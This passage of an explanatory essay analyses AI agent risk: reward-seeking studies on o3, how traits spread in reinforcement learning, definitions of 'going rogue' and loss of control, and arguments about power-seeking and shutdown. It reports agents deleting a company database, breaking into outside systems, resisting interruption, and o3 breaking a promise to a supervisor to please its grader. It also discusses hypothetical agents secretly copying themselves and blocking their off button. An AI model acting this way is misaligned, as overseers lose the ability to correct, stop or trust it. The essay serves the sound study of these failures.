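Real steps are rarely independent, because many divergences share a cause. Suppose an agent works in sessions of 1,000 steps. In 1% of sessions it misunderstands its task and diverges in a tenth of its steps, and in the rest it never diverges. Its average rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of sessions contain any divergence, and each of those contains around 100. An assessor who knew only the average could not tell this agent from one that diverges once or twice in most sessions. The two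 need different safeguards, because a check at the start of each session would catch most of the first agent's divergences but few of the second's.

Dependence between steps can also increase the risk. Agents tend to lose track of their task in long sessions, so later steps may be more dangerous than earlier ones. An agent may also keep trying different ways around an obstacle. If a restriction stops 99% of attempts, 200 independent attempts have an 87% chance of getting past it at least once, and an agent that learns from its failures could do better. Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so many could go wrong for the same reason at about the same time.

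Many divergences are trivial, and a failed test or an attentive developer will catch some of the rest. The 63% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often agents cause damage, but it shows that a risk too small to notice in a short test can matter a great deal in a long job.

### How training can teach a model to please its grader

The robots in these models try to do what is best for a person, but training does not guarantee that a real AI system has this aim. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A system can score well by doing what its developers intended or by working out what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its attempts, will reward. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second approach *reward-seeking*.

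Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, points out that the spinning boat was reward hacking without reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. A coding model might see that it could rig the tests, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and write honest code. The code is what the developers wanted, but the model might have rigged the tests if it had expected to get away with it. Meinke also thinks reward-seeking explains why OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

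A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users preferred a longer one. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

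If the first copy used the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preferences instead. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI model following them, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

The researchers put the beliefs in documents because a model that read about the grader's preferences in its prompt might suspect it was being tested. They set two parties against each other because changing beliefs about only one had given misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required the compact form, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and used that form.

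To check the method, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, it gave a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

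In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
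|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy with the 9% result kept its promise most of the time, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only its behaviour would have thought it honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports a similar result from a second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

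The study is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this training run, but it is less clear how far the finding extends. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release. The researchers limited their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and they could not rule out that something in the documents favoured one party. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reported an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The two models differ in many ways, including in their training, so the failed replication doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

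### Why traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several training procedures and models. The framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

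The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a separate work, gives a simple formula for how a behaviour spreads. After each batch of attempts, the behaviour's weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, changes by

*k* × *π* × *A*

where *π* is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, *A* is how much better than average those attempts score, and *k* is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour in half of all attempts with a small advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05*k*. One in only 1% of attempts with a large advantage of 2 gains 0.02*k*. The rarer behaviour therefore starts more slowly, but its gains increase as it becomes more common. The report found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its spread better than the starting frequency alone.

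Varied training could favor reward-seeking over narrower tricks. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks of one kind. A trick that works on those tasks can earn a reward on all 1,000, and so can reward-seeking. If training instead has 100 tasks of each of ten kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward on just 100, while reward-seeking can still earn one on all 1,000. In a toy model of this idea in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

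Varied training tasks should also favour a general habit of doing what users want, as long as graders reward it. They favour reward-seeking over this habit only where graders reward something else, such as code that passes weak tests. Developers who vary the tasks therefore also need to improve the graders, or they may replace many narrow faults with a general habit of seeking reward.

### How much leeway to grant

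In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because people face greater risks as they give up control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions this view but leaves the choice to developers. The case for a firm limit is that developers may choose badly, since each step towards full autonomy saves someone time, while the accumulated risk may not show up until much later.

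OpenAI takes a more permissive view of a narrower question. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it removed much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It explained that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, while staying within firm limits and under human oversight. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is close to intention-based control.

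The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI keeps human oversight and Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that have none. The harder disagreement is over how much judgement to trust a model with between full human control and none. The PocketOS deletion can be used to argue for more judgement or for less. The rule that the agent quoted did not literally cover the deletion, and a longer list of rules might have missed the next case too. But the agent guessed when it had to use its own judgement.

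Milli's trial period suggests a practical compromise, in which an agent starts with little leeway and gains more as its choices prove to match what people wanted. The o3 results are a reason for caution, because a reward-seeking agent would also do well in a trial if it knew people were checking. A good record justifies more leeway where mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, the shop might let a proven agent edit and test code without asking, but require a person's approval before it deletes customer data.

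## Going rogue and loss of control: what the phrases mean

Many reports of the PocketOS deletion said that the agent had "gone rogue". People use the phrase both for a machine that breaks one rule and for a machine that escapes human control for good, so on its own it explains little about what happened. Five questions help to separate the cases:

1. Was the act unauthorised?
2. Did the machine have evidence of that?
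3. Whose goal did the act serve?
4. Did the machine conceal the act or resist correction?
5. Could people still stop the machine?

In this account, a machine *goes rogue* if it does something it had evidence was unauthorised, without any person directing it to, and conceals the act or resists correction. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. It is defined separately because it depends on people's defences as well as on the machine's behaviour.

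### Answering the questions

A machine's authority comes from its principal, who often leaves the limits unstated. Nobody needs to tell the shop's coding agent to stay out of the staff's medical records. It is less clear whether the agent may repair a second fault in a file it was already editing.

Asking about evidence avoids having to decide whether a machine "knows" anything. A written rule, a refused password or an operator's "no" would all count as evidence. Investigators can check whether the evidence was in the session record, and they can restart the agent from the same point with the evidence removed. If the agent then behaves differently, the evidence was affecting its choices.

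A machine's action may serve its assigned task, an aim it acquired in training, a dishonest user, an outsider, or nobody. Which of these it serves is often the hardest question to answer, because the same command can occur in any of these cases.

Erasing part of the log or answering a direct question falsely is much stronger evidence of concealment than omitting a detail. An omission alone isn't enough, since an agent that summarises 300 steps has to leave most of them out. A machine resists correction if it keeps going after being told to stop, or disables the means of telling it to stop.

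Being able to stop a machine is different from being able to stop one of its acts. The PocketOS deletion was too quick to interrupt, but Crane could still prevent the agent from doing anything else.

### Six kinds of failure

The answers separate six kinds of failure, all of them unauthorised by the principal:

| Failure | Example from the shop | Evidence that it was unauthorised | Whose goal | Concealment or resistance |
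|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A software fault makes the agent refund every order twice | None | Nobody's | No |
| Misuse | An employee has the agent copy card numbers to sell | Usually | The employee's | If the employee wants it |
| Hijacking | Hidden text in a customer review makes the agent send out passwords | Often | An outsider's | If the outsider wants it |
| Overreach | The agent publishes a repair using a password it found | Usually | The assigned task's | No |
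| Disobedience | The agent rewrites a file that the developer told it to leave alone | Yes | The task's, or an aim from training | No, if it stops when told |
| Rogue deployment | The agent secretly runs copies of itself on the company's servers | Yes | The task's, or an aim from training | Yes |

The PocketOS deletion was overreach. The agent was still trying to fix the credential mismatch, and it described the deletion when Crane asked, so by this definition it did not go rogue, although headlines said it did.

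The categories can overlap, and an incident can move from one to another. If the agent that used a password it had found then deleted the record of doing so, its overreach would become a case of going rogue. Hijacking can look the same as going rogue until someone finds the outsider's text in the record. A rogue deployment, the failure that METR has assessed at AI companies, might begin with an agent that starts extra copies of itself to finish its work sooner.

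This definition of "rogue" is narrower than everyday usage. Many people would call a machine rogue if it openly did something terrible and then stopped when told, but here that counts as disobedience. The definition is narrower because people can correct an open failure once they see it, and a machine that hides its actions or resists correction makes that harder. The categories don't rank failures by harm, and a malfunction may kill more people than a rogue machine does.

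### What counts as losing control

The main definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss has to last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also quotes the first International AI Safety Report, which also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition of that report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

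Suppose the shop's agent copies itself to a rented server abroad, and the hosting company takes three days to switch it off. The shop arguably lost control of the agent for those three days under the European definition, but it did not under the 2026 report's definition, because regaining control was fairly cheap, though slow.

A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 uses a much broader definition. As quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, it includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Read literally, that would cover the PocketOS deletion and many ordinary software faults. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition, people may "cry wolf" over minor events, which would make the serious threat look speculative.

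The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes *active* from *passive* loss of control. In active loss, an AI system undermines human control, for example by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer oversee them effectively. Uuk and colleagues write that both competition and trust in the systems' decisions can lead to passive loss, as those decisions become too complex or opaque for people to check.

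For example, the shop might let agents set its prices, choose its suppliers and answer its customers. After five years, the employees who used to do this work have left and nobody understands how the agents make decisions. The owner can still switch the agents off, but the shop would then have to close. The owner has little real control, even though no agent has done anything unauthorised.

Passive loss has received less study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses its discussion of loss of control on the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues exclude the passive kind from their review. The two kinds require different evidence, because testing whether a model will resist shutdown doesn't show whether a company could manage without it.

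### How bad and for how long

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They first looked for a usable definition in other industries and found that the phrase meant too many different things. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity that someone has gained access to personal data. They then plotted 12 scenarios from the AI literature, using economic damage as a rough measure of both properties, and proposed three degrees:

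- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic damage falls below the level at which the US government treats an event as nationally significant.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible. Human extinction is the main example.

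The PocketOS deletion would be a deviation, as would most of the incidents people describe as agents going rogue, however alarming to the people involved. Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are meant to guide intuition and are not exact.

The three degrees leave a gap because severity and persistence don't always rise together. The 2025 report points out that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. An agent could similarly copy itself from one neglected computer to another for decades, wasting a little electricity on each. If nobody could get rid of it, it wouldn't be a deviation, but it would do too little damage to be bounded or strict loss of control. Economic damage also measures the effects of losing control rather than the loss itself, so a system that nobody could stop would score close to zero if it had so far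 done no harm.

Reserving "loss of control" for disasters creates the opposite problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the 2026 report's definition partly because that definition limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which helps in planning for emergencies. The 2025 report instead treats the consequences of losing control as a separate question and says they would not necessarily be catastrophic.

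### One without the other

A machine can go rogue while people keep control of it. Suppose the shop's agent secretly starts a copy of itself on a company server and deletes the log entry. A security engineer notices the extra computing bill, deletes the copy and cancels the agent's password. The agent acted against evidence of its limits and hid what it did, but the engineer never lost the ability to stop it. Uuk and colleagues similarly say that *alignment*, meaning that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend, is enough for control but isn't necessary, since good enough safety measures might control an unaligned system.

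People can also lose control without any machine going rogue, either through passive loss or because someone deliberately causes it. According to the 2025 report, one person with a capable enough system might tell it to resist interference and ignore later requests, if nothing prevented this. The person might act out of malice or a belief that AI should take over. The report quotes a prominent machine-learning researcher who has argued that "we should not resist succession". If the person later changed their mind, the system would not stop, because it would still be following the original instruction. This is misuse by the person, even though everyone, including that person, loses control.

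A fault can have the same result. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions could occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. Thousands of well-intentioned agents managing an electricity grid might all receive a faulty update at once and lock out the engineers trying to make repairs, even though the agents had no goal of keeping anyone out.

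### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a rogue military machine describes something that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator had the final say on every strike. The drone missed out on points when the operator refused a strike, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send orders.

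The society included the story in its summary of the conference, and news outlets around the world reported it as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. He still considered the outcome plausible.

Suppose each site in the story is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three strikes in ten. A drone that obeys averages 7 points per site, and one that cannot receive a "no" gets 10, so the drone has an incentive to silence the operator. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Hamilton's drone gains nothing from the operator's judgement. A penalty of 100 points for killing the operator would deter the drone from doing that, but not from destroying the tower. Awarding points only for strikes the operator has approved would work better, because silencing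 the operator would then earn nothing.

But a thought experiment can't show how likely a real system is to find this strategy. A drone trained by trial and error could discover it only if the simulation included an operator it could attack and stopped the vetoes when the operator died. Without such a simulation, the drone would need enough general knowledge to work out that killing the operator would stop the vetoes. Hamilton's story assumes one of these conditions.

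If the events had happened as told, "rogue" would fit. The operator's "no" was evidence that the strike was unauthorised, nobody directed the drone to attack the operator, and the attack removed the means of correction. Destroying the tower was just as rogue, even though it complied with the new rule against killing the operator. Changing one feature at a time gives different results:

| Change to the story | Result |
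|---|---|
| The drone mistakes the operator's vehicle for a missile launcher | Malfunction, because it had no evidence that the strike was unauthorised |
| An enemy takes over the radio link and orders the attack | Hijacking |
| The operator orders a strike that the commander has forbidden | Misuse by the operator |
| The drone accepts every veto but crosses a closed border to reach an approved target | Overreach |
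| It destroys a forbidden site, reports the strike and returns when told | Disobedience |
| The link fails, and the drone carries on because its commanders authorised it to | Not rogue, although nobody can stop it for the moment |
| A second operator switches the drone off after the attack | Still rogue, but people have kept control |

Disobedience is the closest case to the original, since the drone ignores a direct "no" in both. The difference is that if a drone returns when told, its operator can ground it before the next flight.

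### The objection that no agent is rogue

Someone might object that Hamilton's drone was only doing what its designers had rewarded it for. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, makes this argument about agents in general, claiming that a "rogue" agent does exactly what people told it or allowed it to do. For example, a navigation system told to reach the airport as fast as possible might send a car through a park.

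But this confuses permission with instruction, since nobody had told the agent to delete PocketOS's database. Trent also reports tests in which agents overrode attempts to interrupt them to finish a task. Even if the task explains why, "obedience" is an odd word for ignoring an order to stop. Trent's remedies, including narrow permissions and human approval for major actions, are sensible whichever word people use.

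In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it helps companies avoid blame. Higgins argues that the word implies independently choosing to do something prohibited, and that AI cannot think for itself or act independently. Some of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside databases after failing to collect information by ordinary means. Higgins found no sign that OpenAI had forbidden this, and thought the company could simply have told the agents not to do it.

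An action can be unauthorised even if nobody has banned it. An employee sent to gather public information has no authority to break into a government database, even if the employer never mentioned burglary. On the facts Higgins gives, though, the agents were still pursuing their assigned task, and nothing suggests that they hid what they did or resisted correction. Their behaviour was therefore overreach, and Higgins may be right to reject "rogue" for these cases but still be wrong that no agent could ever deserve the word.

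Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made a similar complaint at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) quotes him as saying that if a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" According to Brinsa, he added that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done as it was told. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

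The concern about blame has some support. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people held a user much less responsible for a hacking when the AI had chosen the method. The researchers changed what happened in the story, not what the machine was called, but a company would clearly benefit if the public believed its agent had made the important choices.

### Why responsibility can stay with people

Explaining what happened does not necessarily settle who is to blame. If a dog slips its lead and bites someone, the dog's behaviour explains the bite, but the owner may still have to pay. Likewise, an agent's choice of command may explain a deletion, but people are still responsible for giving it the means. As Brinsa points out, someone selected the model, connected it to tools, issued its passwords and decided which actions needed approval.

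Often several people share the responsibility. Brinsa gives the example of an agent that handles a customer's complaint. An employee asks for a draft reply, the employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails out private information, no single instruction explains the leak, and investigators would have to ask which of the three could reasonably have prevented it.

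Ferguson's comparison with a tool works best when a person ordered the action, so it helps less with the PocketOS deletion, which nobody ordered. Brinsa also notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and that in 2024 Ferguson opposed holding Rytr, an AI writing service, liable merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews. Ferguson argued then that a provider is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law. Under a similar test for agents, a company's liability might depend on whether it had reason to expect the agent's behaviour, and each reported incident would make it harder for the company to claim that it did not.

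Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also wants regulators to use existing laws against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Those laws may not cover every case. In Senate testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The main US statute applies to a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer. If an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone committed the crime, whatever the company calls its agent.

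Dropping the word "rogue" would not close that gap and could make incidents harder to investigate. If the shop's agent had secretly copied itself to another server, the shop might owe its customers compensation in any case. But its engineers would still need to know that the agent had hidden the copy, because they would then have to look for other copies and stop relying on any log the agent could edit.

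## The argument from goals and autonomy to loss of control

Behind the worry that machines could escape human control there is a general argument, which has five premises:

1. People will build useful machines that pursue long-range goals with wide leeway.
2. Some of those goals will diverge from what people intended.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.
4. Some machines will act on this.
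5. The people responsible will fail to notice or stop them.

If all five are true, people will lose control of at least some machines. The argument concerns only active loss of control.

An agent would satisfy all five premises if it slightly misread its task, took a little extra access to finish it and went unnoticed for an afternoon. A catastrophe requires much stronger versions of the premises, and most of the dispute is about whether the evidence for the mild versions supports the strong ones.

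### Will people build machines like this?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects people to build agents even though it may be possible to build very capable AI that has no goals, because a system that can carry out complex plans alone can replace human labour. A shop that saves money by having an agent repair the checkout could save more by having it keep the whole website running, and more again by asking it to increase sales over the next year. Each job lasts longer than the one before and leaves more choices to the agent.

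One objection is that narrow tools could do the same work. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, since most existing technology works without desires. The engineer Eric Drexler has developed this idea into what he calls Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems with limited tasks together provide what people hoped to get from one general agent. The shop could use one tool to find slow pages, another to propose repairs and another to test them, while an employee decides what to do next. Ordinary institutions already work like this. A large company can carry out a plan lasting decades although each employee has a limited job, a budget and a manager.

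However, the employee is the slowest part of the arrangement, and a competitor can replace the employee with an agent that uses the same tools. The combination then pursues a long-range goal even though none of the tools does. Claude Code's users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience, which goes some way in this direction, but most of the agent's turns are short and people still make most of the planning decisions. So there is better evidence that agents are given wide leeway than that they pursue long-range goals. This premise also depends on what people choose to build, so laws or company policies could make it false.

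### Will small divergences become large ones?

Incomplete instructions, flawed rewards and aims acquired in training make it almost certain that a machine's goals will differ somewhat from what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that such a difference isn't enough to make a machine dangerous. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe on purpose, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that this loss seemed worth it.

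The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad replies that such failures are easy to imagine if designers have to write a goal as a simple formula, but that language models understand much more of what people mean. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and said its aim would be to save lives.

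However, a model can understand what people want without acting on it, and what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what an agent will do. Thorstad also discusses a simple game-playing program that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad argues that a language model is unlikely to make this mistake because it can explain why it is a mistake. Yet the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes collected useless keys too. More seriously, o3 increasingly sided with its grader against OpenAI's leadership as its training went on.

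Neither example is nearly as extreme as Russell's, and the o3 versions lacked the usual safety training. Thorstad is right that no known case shows divergence on the scale needed for a catastrophe. But the examples do show that a model can understand what people mean and still diverge.

### Why most goals might favour staying on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used ideas from microeconomics to argue that almost any efficient goal-directed system would develop the same four drives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises them as drives to become more efficient, protect the system's goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody would have to program these drives in. Even a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid shutdown during a game, because it can't win once it is off.

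The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated this in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things are useful for many different final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that we can infer almost nothing about a system's final goals from its intelligence. Together they suggest that we could predict some of what a highly capable machine would do without knowing its final goals.

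For years this argument had little mathematics behind it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied some. To illustrate the idea, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose one of three others, A, B and C. We don't know what it values, so we assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four outcomes at random. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the total, the best outcome is A, B or C, so the agent stays on.

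Any four different values give the same result, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best. If staying on leads to a choice of *n* outcomes, the share of random preferences that favour staying on is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% when *n* is 99.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and gets a reward in each. They compare two actions, where the options the first leaves open include a copy of the options the second leaves open, with the states relabelled. Any set of rewards can be rearranged among the states, as in the 24 assignments in the small case. Under some further conditions, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

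They define *power* as the average value an agent can achieve across many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has an average value of 1/2. If staying on lets the agent choose among three outcomes, the best of them has an average value of 3/4, so the agent has more power if it stays on.

The result about shutdown covers agents that always act optimally and care about their average reward over an unlimited future, and real agents do neither. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the requirement of optimality. Its version applies to any decision-making procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to several others by changing its settings. In an example from the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to a choice between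 a cherry and an apple. Four of the six ways of ranking these three outcomes put a fruit first. The theorem doesn't cover a program that would head for the ghost whatever its settings.

None of these results proves that machines will take resources from people. Turner and colleagues offer that only as a conjecture.

### What critics say about the counting argument

The small case depends on the agent being able to choose among A, B and C. If staying on instead led to one of them at random, the agent would compare the value of shutdown with the average of the other three. Staying on would then be better in only 12 of the 24 arrangements. Gallow proves more generally that in a one-off choice between any two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

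Gallow finds that three biases remain when desires are random. Agents lean towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards having more choices later. The last explains the result in the small case, but it isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with roulette (play once and stop, play twice and stop, and so on). An agent with random desires will therefore probably play, even though it may die.

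Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because it would take too long and they might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false but contains some truth.

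Thorstad objects to the counting. He imagines designers replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland offers four outcomes and staying in the real world offers three, an agent with random preferences will favour Dreamland four times in seven. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, which gives designers an easy solution, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, so their number wouldn't matter. In the second case, it is unclear why the number of states should matter in the original argument.

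Real machines also don't get their goals at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a robber's values, but Thorstad wasn't equally likely to end up with either set. Upbringing made the first far more likely, and training can do the same for a machine.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that training settles what an agent values in the situations it meets, and that every pattern of values elsewhere is equally likely. In a new situation, most of those patterns could then favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this ignores how learning works. Someone who has learned not to steal ordinary snakes will not be undecided about stealing an albino one. Language models also apply what they have learned to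 new cases, though not perfectly. This makes the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, but a model may still carry over a different lesson from the one its developers intended.

### What remains of the convergence thesis

Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results, and proves that agents with random goals do tend to choose power in this sense. But many real choices involve different kinds of power that nobody can rank without knowing the agent's goals.

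Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The values below show what two different agents would get:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (worth 0) and is happy with the rest (worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
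| Likes one outcome (worth 1) and cares for none of the rest (worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the best outcome. We can't predict which option an agent will take without knowing which kind it is.

Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted, so such power would serve most goals unless getting it required great sacrifice. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about a machine that could overpower everyone else than about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and must give things up to seek more power. An agent can also have power over outcomes without taking it from anyone else. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would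 each happily accept anyone else's choice, each has complete power over the toppings.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a simpler reply that doesn't rely on random goals. If a machine has to run for a certain time to achieve its goal, shutting it down early means it achieves less of that goal. An agent whose job is to keep the shop's website running all year will do less of that job if someone switches it off in March. This seems to me the best support for the premise, but it covers only goals that take time and require that particular machine to keep working.

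It also gives the agent only *a* reason to avoid shutdown, which the agent's other values may outweigh. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, partly because they care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

Philosophers disagree about other parts of the thesis. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making it more probable.

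### Would machines act on these reasons?

Most people would find more money useful, but they don't rob banks, even when they might get away with it. Thorstad uses this comparison to show that the argument must establish both that some machines would seek power and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity, despite anything else they valued.

Developers could try to build in restraint by training machines to accept shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, and doesn't care how either comes about. If it leaves its off button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. Blocking the button would reduce that chance to 10% and raise the expected value to 9.4, so the agent blocks it. If shutdown were worth 12, the agent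 would press the button itself. Unless it values the two outcomes equally, it has a reason to block the button or press it.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, while still wanting to do well within whatever time they have. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents this way to collect coins in grid games. Thorstad objects that such agents achieve less. If a short game offers one coin and a longer game offers nine, an ordinary agent will extend the game and collect nine. A neutral agent is equally likely to play either length, so it averages five, and the loss grows with the number of coins in the longer game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The loss may be acceptable for an agent that could do great damage, but a company would be reluctant to accept it for one that repairs checkouts.

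Thorstad prefers an agent that responds to the request itself. A dog may want to eat something horrible it has found and still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game, so an agent that cares about the consequences has a reason to comply. But this relies on the agent caring about what people want, which the second premise calls into question.

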